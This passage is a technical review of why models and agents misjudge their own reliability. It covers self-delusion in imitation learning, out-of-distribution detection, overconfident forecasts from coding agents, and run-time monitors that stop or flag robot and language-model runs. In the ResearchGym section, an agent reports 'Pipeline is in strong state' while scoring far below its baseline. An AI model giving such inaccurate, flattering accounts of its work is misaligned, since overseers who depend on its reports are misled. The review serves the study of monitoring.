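A model can become certain of something it guessed, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. A model then learns from recordings of what the expert opened and found, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew.

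In every recording, the opened box contains the prize. If the expert opens box 1, the model is right to predict a prize with certainty. Now suppose the model has to choose. Nothing tells it where the prize is, so it picks at random, and the pick is box 1. If the software treats this choice like the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

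The real chance is still 1/2. The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't, and they don't apply to a random pick. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(choice), which drops those two factors from the calculation:

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2

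The model can then learn only from what it finds in the box.

Over many steps, self-delusion can outweigh real evidence. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. With ordinary conditioning, each play of a machine multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should cut those odds to a third, but the play and the loss together double them. Five straight losses on one machine therefore raise the probability that it is the best from 20% to 89%. If the plays are treated as interventions, the same losses lower it to 0.1%.

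Ortega and colleagues ran three 20-round simulations with ordinary conditioning and three with interventions. Two of the three with ordinary conditioning settled on a wrong machine, while all three with interventions chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds.

Similarly, a language model may write that cheeseburgers are on the menu as a guess. That sentence then stays in its input, where it looks like it was written by someone who knew it was true, because people who write such sentences have usually seen the menu.

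The problem disappears if the model has all the information the expert had, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. It is small when outside observations make the situation clear, such as when a long prompt fully describes the task. A rollout has no new observations, so the danger is greatest there if the starting input leaves out important facts. More data and larger models don't help, because predicting a prize with probability 1 is correct for the recordings. By contrast, DAgger matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert.

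Training can provide the remedy if an expert can correct the model's own actions, as in DAgger, and knows the hidden facts. This training generally fails with recordings alone. If the model opens a different box from the one in the recording, only someone who knows where the prize was can say what the model would have found. Ortega and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

Some evidence suggests that language models have the same bias. A language model, unlike a person, can estimate its confidence in an answer with no memory of having chosen it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, and found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, and resisted changing it. But the models also gave too much weight to advice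 that contradicted them, which self-delusion doesn't explain.

### Why a high probability does not mean a familiar input

A generative model learns which inputs are probable, so a low probability might indicate that an input is unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with Glow, a model that can compute the exact probability density of a picture. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, then showed it photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN.

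The score was the negative logarithm of the density in bits, divided by the number of values in the picture, so a lower score means a more probable picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures scored 3.464 on average and house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the log density of a house-number picture was about 3,300 bits higher on average. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

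Yet the model trained on CIFAR-10 never produces anything like a house number. A biased coin shows how a highly probable outcome can still never appear. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are about 10^28 of those, so in practice the all-heads sequence never comes up. An output is called typical if its log-probability is close to the average for the distribution. The all-heads sequence is not typical because its log-probability is well above that average.

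*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposes flagging inputs that the model finds too probable as well as too improbable. The test compares the average log-probability of a batch of inputs with the average for the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of batches of CIFAR-10 images.

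The test misses unfamiliar inputs whose average score matches that of the training data. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of different subjects, even when each batch had 150 pictures. With a model trained on celebrity faces, the scores for faces and for CIFAR pictures were so alike that no threshold could separate them. The test also assumes that inputs are independent, while successive states in a rollout depend on one another.

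Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the preference for house numbers with a standard formula:

average score = divergence of the inputs from the model + entropy of the inputs

Entropy measures how unpredictable the inputs are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar photographs have an entropy of 3.4 bits per value and the model fits them perfectly, so they score 3.4. Simpler pictures with an entropy of 1.4 and a divergence of 1 score 1.4 + 1 = 2.4, so they look more familiar than the training data. Even a perfect model can therefore make this mistake. But the formula doesn't explain why the divergence is so small. If the two kinds of picture had nothing in common, a perfect model would give an infinite divergence, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that imperfect models are probably part of the cause.

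One repair is to subtract an estimate of the picture's complexity. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses the picture's size after ordinary file compression as the estimate. To count as familiar, a simple picture then has to be more probable than its simplicity alone would make it. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture is scored as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5.

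| Unfamiliar pictures | Model | Probability alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Glow | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Random noise | Glow | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction works well when the unfamiliar pictures differ in complexity and much less well when they resemble the training data.

In a rollout, whether raw probability reveals drift therefore depends on the direction of the drift. A video that dissolves into noise should become less probable under the model, but one that fades into a nearly still picture may become more probable. The repeated text that Pipis and colleagues studied behaves like the fading video.

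### What detectors can learn from familiar examples

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution, usually after seeing only examples from it. Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that no method can learn to do this in every setting. No detector can perfectly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs where the two overlap, and some cases are impossible even without overlap.

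*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough for detection, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many ways of dividing the two. Detection becomes possible if a gap of known width separates the two kinds. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest, and it accepts more of the familiar region as it gets more examples. Detection is also possible without a gap if the two kinds don't overlap and at least one has a smooth density.

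A rollout seldom has such a gap, because it starts at a real state and drifts away in small steps, so its early errors lie right next to the training data. However, these theorems assume that no examples of the unfamiliar inputs are available, and the developer of a loop can produce as many as needed by running it. Cai and Lin trained their classifier of real and predicted weather this way. Such a classifier can identify whether a state is real or predicted, but it doesn't estimate how wrong the next forecast will be.

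Many popular detectors start from an ordinary classifier and treat an uncertain label as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an uncertain label and an unfamiliar input are different things. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them, because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes airplanes from cats and dogs. A familiar photograph may also get an uncertain label because it shows several objects.

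Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, methods based on the classifiers' output scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures. Detection improved only slowly as the models and their training data grew. A language model trained to judge how one sentence relates to another was 96.3% accurate on familiar text, but the same methods accepted more than 90% of examples from two other collections.

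One of those two collections has the same question about other sentences, so the model may well have answered many of its examples correctly. Failing to flag an unfamiliar input does no harm if the model handles it well. A loop needs an estimate of how wrong the next output will be, and familiarity indicates that only indirectly.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

There is good reason to expect language models to be calibrated on familiar questions, because the log loss used to train them is lowest on average when their probabilities match the actual frequencies. This applies to the probabilities of tokens, but there is also evidence about whole answers. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as showing that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

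Kaddour and colleagues asked whether this ability extends to long tasks. Three models worked on 100 software engineering tasks that required changing, on average, about 107 lines across four files. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished change.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
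|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would have been little better than a random one. Estimates made after the work were high again, probably because the copy's input then included a finished change that looked plausible.

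Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it, although they used less information. The chance that a successful task got a higher estimate than a failed one was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first estimate was 45% because the copy did not know the exact name the browser engine would require. The estimate made after seeing a plausible but wrong change was 82%.

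The estimates were too high on average, and they barely separated good work from bad. The first fault is easy to fix with a record of past results; rescaling GPT's estimates cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. The second is more serious, because a copy that gave every GPT task a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which work to check.

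Telling the copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered its estimates, which improved calibration. GPT's estimates fell equally on right and wrong changes, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. Claude's fell by 16 points on wrong changes and 8 on right ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. This suggests that the search found some real bugs, though again the sample was too small to be sure.

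Confidence follows accuracy better across sets of tasks that differ in difficulty. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. Every model gave lower estimates on the harder of two sets, but its estimates fell by less than its success rate.

| Model | Overconfidence, easier tasks | Overconfidence, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
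| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

Most of the overconfidence was already present on the easier set, so the extra difficulty added little. These estimates come from the start of a task, before the model's own outputs could affect them, so they can't show whether its confidence would have tracked the errors it made along the way.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents doing AI research, describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" late in a very long run, when its average score was about 17. The baseline it was supposed to improve on scored 3,395. The agent made such statements after changing the code or launching a new job, not after measuring results. This is one transcript, though *ResearchGym* reports subtler versions of the behavior in many runs. The agent could have discovered the problem at any time by comparing its score with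 the baseline's.

### Correcting their own errors and other people's

If a model recognized its own errors, it could correct them without outside help, but earlier research gives little evidence that models can do this. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones when they tried. A review of the field found that self-correction succeeded only in tasks exceptionally well suited to it.

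Tsui measured a blind spot in which models correct a planted mistake in the user's message but not in their own answer, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain why models miss their own errors. The blind spot was 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, which is below the average for the open models but still large. Models don't state their confidence in these tests, but a model that continues from an error without correcting it is acting as if the error were right.

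Tsui also traced the effect inside two smaller models by measuring the average difference in internal activity, at the end of a planted mistake, between the two versions of the test. Shifting the activity along this difference, from "own answer" towards "user's message", made the models correct more of the mistakes in their own answers. A random shift of the same size mostly did not. The models could therefore draw on information about the error that they normally did not use.

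The position of the text doesn't always have this effect. Kaddour and colleagues also had models judge finished software changes, both their own and other models'. GPT's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own changes, but Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's changes than for its own. The models were overconfident in every combination, so a preference for their own work can't be the main cause.

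The best evidence that models can learn to notice errors comes from training in reasoning. In Tsui's tests with an error in the model's own text, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with thinking turned off and 89.4% with it on. In two of three tests, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning examples did slightly better with its own mistakes than with the user's. However, prompting thinking models to verify their own work helped little in the running-sum test.

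It is less clear how much this helps with errors that arise naturally. The real errors in Tsui's tests were all ones that models had left uncorrected, so the results don't measure how many others the models noticed and fixed while working. The three coding models that were overconfident about their finished work had also been trained to reason, so the ability to fix a visible arithmetic error may not carry over to judging a hundred lines of code.

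### When several models agree

Developers can train several models on the same data, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ, instead of relying on one model's confidence estimate. They hope the predictions will differ more on inputs that the training data doesn't cover well. Yu and colleagues based their planning penalty on a related signal.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that they all share. Suppose the true rule is y = x², but every model can only fit a straight line, and the training data are spread evenly over x between 0 and 1. The best line is then y = x − 1/6, which predicts about 9.8 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. If each model trains on its own sample of 100 points, their predictions at x = 10 typically differ by about 0.3. With 10,000 points each, they differ by only about 0.03, but they are all still too low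 by about 90.

Li and colleagues make the same point about classifiers. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model best fits the training data, and this uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, no matter how unfamiliar the next input is. They tested this with a related method that tracks many possible settings of a classifier's last layer. As the training set grew, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures, until it was hardly better than a single classifier.

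The three models in the coding experiment came from different companies but still made many of the same mistakes. Before the work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in the finished changes, they agreed on 44%, and 38% of those predictions were right. Their confidence didn't fall with their accuracy. Agreement mostly reflected shared optimism, so it is poor evidence of success, though disagreement is a useful warning.

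### Uncertainty in video and world models

A world model is a learned simulator in which an agent can try out actions before taking them. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) compares seventeen measures of uncertainty for such models. As rollouts drifted, these measures barely changed or moved in the wrong direction, so confidence did not fall with accuracy. According to the paper, this happens because all the measures are based on the prediction, which can look just as definite when the input is unlike anything in training.

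The proposed remedy is to include a measure of uncertainty in each simulated state. This uncertainty accumulates over later steps, so a prediction based on an uncertain state is also treated as uncertain. This addresses part of the problem in the prize-or-frog example, because the model keeps a record that its earlier states were guesses. In tests on four kinds of world model, the new measure detected drifting rollouts before the agent acted on them.

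In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a video model to mark the parts of its own pictures that are likely to be wrong. The model predicts what a robot's camera will show after given movements. A second network takes the model's internal activity as input and estimates the probability q that each small patch is accurate to within a chosen limit. One version of the training uses the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the patch was accurate and 0 if not. If a patch is accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for q = 0.7 and 0.3 for q = 1, so the score favors the q that matches the actual accuracy rate over the one that overstates it.

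On new recordings from the same collection, the probabilities were well calibrated, but they were much less reliable for identifying the worst patches. The correlation between confidence and the size of the error was −0.373 in one version of the method and −0.172 in another, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In a third version, the correlation was positive until Mei and colleagues restricted the range of errors. Probabilities can be well calibrated without identifying the worst patches, because a network that gave every patch the same probability, equal to the overall success rate, would also be well calibrated.

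Mei and colleagues then tested the model on a real robot under unfamiliar conditions, such as strange lighting, new background objects or a towel attached to the gripper. They recorded ten runs for each of five kinds of change. In the examples they show, the marked areas grew as the pictures got worse and often coincided with objects the model had invented. Confidence fell with accuracy in these cases, but the evidence is mainly visual, and Mei and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution.

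They also acknowledge that the model may lose information about which patches were uncertain, because it sees only a limited number of earlier frames. This weakness matters especially in long rollouts. A carrot that the model invented with low confidence could later appear in the input with nothing to mark it as uncertain.

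## Trials of monitors that stop a loop or call for help

A run-time monitor watches a loop and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Its designer chooses a signal to watch, a threshold for raising an alarm, and an action to take. After an alarm, the software can stop the run, reset it, cut a simulated rollout short or ask a person for help. Most trials score only the signal, but a monitor with a good signal can still make results worse if its alarms come too often, come too late or trigger the wrong action.

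### Failure detectors for robots

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for diffusion policies that plan several actions at a time. Such a policy might plan 16 actions, carry out eight and then plan again, so the new plan overlaps the old one. If the plans keep differing where they overlap, the robot is probably behaving erratically. But two sensible plans can also differ by chance, for instance by passing an obstacle on different sides. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time, measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets over the overlap, and adds up these distances during the run.

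This check misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. So Sentinel also sends the video so far to a model that can interpret images and asks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something. In simulated tests where most failures were of this steady kind, the consistency check alone caught 44% of them, and the two checks together caught 93%. Using both raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

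They also tested Sentinel on a real robot that had to push a chair, in ten failed and ten successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Video check | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

These results are good, but the sample is very small. One false alarm in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

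Another possible signal is the policy's internal activity. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs to recognize failure from this activity. On simulated tasks not used in training, the network's average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. AUROC here is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful runs because a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Using the detection score that worked best in each test, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after the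 tests. In the same simulations, Sentinel's consistency check usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished, leaving little time to act.

A detector trained only on successful runs may flag unfamiliar scenes as failures. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of a box that robots had to close, several measures of how unfamiliar the scene looked raised an alarm in every successful run.

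### False alarms in long runs

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If its false-alarm rate is f per step and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a fault-free run of T steps is

1 − (1 − f)^T

With f = 1% and T = 100, this is 63%. To keep it at 5%, the monitor must raise false alarms on at most about one step in 2,000.

In practice, alarms at different steps are rarely independent, because a monitor that raises an alarm at one step usually raises another at the next. If runs last 100 steps, a 1% false alarm rate per step could mean that one run in 100 has a false alarm at every step, or that every run has exactly one. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms over whole runs.

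If failures are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate per run is low. Suppose 5% of runs fail and the monitor catches 90% of them. In 1,000 runs, it raises 45 correct alarms. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful runs, that adds about 48 false alarms, more than half of the total. With a false-alarm rate of 63%, there are about 600 false alarms, and only 7% of all alarms are correct.

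The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes a monitor for dialogs and agents that can be adjusted to give earlier alarms in a safety-critical system or fewer false alarms in a busy support service.

### Thresholds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. A simple version works as follows:

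1. Collect 99 successful runs and record the highest failure score in each.
2. Sort these 99 scores and use the 95th, counting from the lowest, as the threshold.
3. Raise an alarm if the score in a new run ever exceeds it.

If the new run is successful and resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. This holds even if the steps within a run depend strongly on one another, because the calculation uses only one number per run. But a limit this low requires enough runs. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair test on ten, which can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

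FAIL-Detect and *SAFE* use a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because a score that is normal while a robot grips an object may be unusual while the robot carries it. In all these versions, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. A loop can break this assumption when drift takes the model to unfamiliar states, when retraining changes its behavior, or when an agent's earlier actions have changed the files it works on. The monitor can also break it, because each intervention changes the states that follow. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions,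 and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states that exchangeability holds only approximately for new tasks.

When Xu and colleagues gave real robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds set under familiar conditions often flagged most runs, including successful ones. Many of the successful runs were slower or jerkier than before, which raised their scores. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but those runs had to be collected first. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead trains and calibrates detectors on deliberately altered cases, which can prepare them only for changes that resemble the alterations.

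Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as results come in. A simple rule is to update it after every successful run:

next threshold = threshold + η × (a − α)

Here a is 1 if the run had a false alarm and 0 if not, α is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. Adding up the changes over n successful runs gives

share with a false alarm = α + (last threshold − first threshold) / (ηn)

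If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. Therefore, with η = 0.05 and 1,000 successful runs, the share ends up within about two percentage points of the target, even if conditions change throughout.

This restores the guarantee only as an average over many runs, so all the false alarms could still come in the week after a change. The rule also depends on whether each flagged run would have succeeded, which developers can't observe if the monitor stops the run. They would have to let some flagged runs continue, at some risk, to keep the threshold up to date.

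### When stopping a robot is worth it

An accurate alarm is useful only if the run can still be saved. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving the full state of a simulated robot at regular points and restarting it from each one with different responses. A failed run counted as recoverable if a response succeeded at least half the time from any of its saved points. When the robot carried on as before, only 14 of one policy's 66 failed runs were recoverable. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, may let go of the object and backs away, raised the number to 34. In a weaker version of the policy, the same script did worse than carrying on, with 43 of 51 failures recoverable compared with 50 of 51.

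Alarms also came late. In the 14 failures that were recoverable by carrying on, the median last chance to recover was at step 44 of 220. A monitor that checked how long the robot's hand had stayed nearly still raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Early last chances are hard for any monitor to catch, and a random alarm would have missed about 73% of them.

The other option is to stop and reset. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 unit to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only time. For the stillness monitor, the saving was 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. A false alarm adds about 1.24 units, because it requires a reset and a new attempt at a run that would have succeeded. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 early stops.

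In this test, 14% of runs failed and the monitor caught 88% of the failures, so false alarms were tolerable in at most 1.0% of successful runs. The actual rate was 7.25%, although the monitor's threshold was set for 5%. Even for a detector that identified every failure at the first step, the limit would be about 3.3%. A detector modelled on *SAFE* did worse on new tasks, with false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs at the same 5% target.

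This calculation depends heavily on the costs. In the simulation, every failure was a robot running out of time, and nothing broke. Stopping early is far more useful when failures damage equipment or injure people. The failure rate also matters. The *SAFE*-style detector reduced costs in three of six tests on deliberately weakened policies, and the largest reduction came in the test where 34% of runs failed.

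The usual accuracy scores were misleading because every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so counting a run's steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. The stillness monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared runs over the same early period.

### Monitors of language-model agents

Scores for agent monitors have a similar problem, because some tasks are much harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A monitor that predicts a 10% chance of failure for every attempt at the first task and a 90% chance for every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90. But it uses no information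 about the individual attempts, so it can't identify which attempts at a task to stop.

They therefore compared successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. Early in a run, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. In one collection of runs by older models, the score rose to 0.65 after 20 turns, but in another collection, from a newer model, it stayed at chance. When they replayed recorded runs on a fixed budget, stopping early increased the number of solved tasks only if the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Spending the budget on tasks the agent was likely to solve was more useful.

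Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, reached a similar result with seven recent models on real software problems. Reading the run so far did not measurably improve their predictions once they knew how hard each problem was and how good each model was. This is disappointing because, in a separate set of repeated runs by two older models, the same model often failed a problem in one attempt and solved it in another. But the alarms mostly flagged hard problems, where a retry is least likely to help.

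New monitors continue to improve on the usual scores. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) beat the strongest alternatives by 12 to 22 percentage points on average on a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This improvement helps in deciding whether to stop a run only if it holds when comparing attempts at the same task.

Early warnings may also be unreliable because agents change course so often. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had web-search agents estimate their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, no signal they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, but by the end, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85. In one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, so doubts about an early search often had little to do with the final answer.

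The table shows what happens if a monitor predicts failure whenever stated confidence is below 90%.

| Time of check | Failures caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 96% | 64% |
| At the end | 76% | 88% |

The halfway check is less useful than it looks, because 62% of runs failed anyway and an alarm added almost no information. For a similar number of steps, restarting after a low-confidence final answer gave better results than making the agent reconsider during the run.

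Waiting until the end works for web searches because they change nothing outside the agent, but it would be too late for an agent that deletes files. In command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects, confidence was more informative halfway through, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. These scores pool different tasks, so they may partly reflect how hard each task was.

### When intervening does harm

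Interrupting an agent can spoil a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94. After an alarm, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its input. On a set of questions that require several facts, this reduced the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 by about 26 percentage points and that of another model, GLM-4.7, by between 0 and 4 points.

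They explain the result with a simple formula. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without the monitor, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Suppose a fraction p of runs would fail without intervention, and that intervening rescues a fraction r of those but breaks a fraction d of the runs that would have succeeded. Intervening then helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on simulated household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervening would help only if more than 82% of runs failed, and 89% did. The formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points, but the best statistically significant gain in the full test of 202 tasks was 2.8. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before using a monitor, though a trial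 that small may give poor estimates if either successes or failures are rare.

Better calibration doesn't fix this, because the right action depends on what each action would achieve. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) restarted agents from the same points to compare different responses. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, intervening was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibration cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

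### Cutting simulated rollouts short

False alarms do much less harm in a learned simulator. If the software stops a simulated rollout too early, it loses only some practice data and can start again from a recorded real state. Kidambi and colleagues' HALT state, for example, ends a simulated rollout when it leaves the situations covered by the training data.

A stopping rule can also limit the total error of a rollout. Suppose u is an upper limit on the error in the simulator's next-state probabilities at each step. The probability of any event over the whole rollout is then wrong by at most the sum of the u values. If we stop when the sum reaches 0.1, a rollout can last 50 steps where the simulator is good (u = 0.002) but only five where it is poor (u = 0.02).

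As in pessimistic planning, a reliable estimate u is hard to find. Fixed short rollouts don't need one, but they also cut off parts that the simulator predicts well.

### Asking an expert only when necessary

DAgger can require an expert's answer for every state the learner visits, which is a lot of work if the expert is a person. Other methods query the expert only when the learner seems uncertain or is about to make a serious mistake.

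Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, propose a method called AdapMen. At each step, it estimates how much worse the learner's action is than the expert's, and the expert takes over if the difference exceeds a threshold p. Let δ be the share of steps on which this happens and ε the learner's error rate on those steps after training. For a run of T steps,

cost(policy) ≤ cost(expert) + pT + δεT²

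The first added term comes from small mistakes that the expert lets pass, and the second from the learner's remaining errors. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a threshold of 0 makes the expert act at every step, and the bound is 10, the same as for behavior cloning. If a threshold of 0.005 reduces δ to 5%, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

In a driving simulator, AdapMen did better than DAgger and used fewer expert actions for training. A method based partly on disagreement among several policies also relied little on the expert, though more than AdapMen did, and drove much worse. In a test with a human expert, letting the expert decide when to take over worked only slightly better than behavior cloning and used more expert actions than AdapMen.

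The theory doesn't limit in advance how often the expert has to take over, because δ depends on the task and the learner. AdapMen also requires the expert's action at every step to decide whether to use it, so it reduces the need for training data more than the need for the expert's attention.

Stronger assumptions allow a strict limit on the number of questions. Suppose one of N candidate policies always takes the same action as the expert. The learner acts alone when all remaining candidates agree and asks the expert when they don't. Each answer rules out at least one candidate, so the learner asks at most N − 1 questions, however long it runs, and never makes a mistake. With a million candidates, it could ask as many as 999,999 questions, or only about 20 if each answer rules out half of those left. If no candidate always matches the expert, the learner may act on a mistake that all remaining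 candidates share, or rule out every candidate.

### Normal-looking errors and missing fallbacks

A monitor cannot catch an error that leaves its signal unchanged. In the simulated flow past a cylinder, the prediction slowly fell out of step with the true flow, but every predicted state looked normal. A wrong fact in an agent's notes can look normal too. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a team of agents in which one gave the town of Horwich at step 3 instead of the correct answer, Bolton, and the managing agent passed the mistake on. A specially trained monitor identified the responsible agent at step 5, while two general-purpose models did not. The name Horwich does not look suspicious by itself, so a monitor has to check it against the question or a source.

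Even a correct alarm is of limited use without a safe fallback. Of the 994 failures that Shi and Assunção studied, 45% were on problems that none of the seven models solved, so switching to another of those models would not have helped. Software can usually stop and leave the problem to a person. But a robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely switch off its motors, and a person who takes over at that moment may have too little time to understand the situation.

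## Systems in use that are corrected from outside

Many working systems take in outside information on a fixed schedule, whether or not a monitor has detected a problem. Few people run such a system without these corrections for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the model and how much from the corrections.

### Weather forecasts

ECMWF has used AIFS for its daily forecasts since February 2025, but no single AIFS forecast runs for more than 15 days. The analysis that each one starts from comes from ECMWF's older, physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the method, called data assimilation, describes a cycle that works roughly as follows:

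1. IFS makes a short forecast from the previous analysis.
2. New observations arrive from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft.
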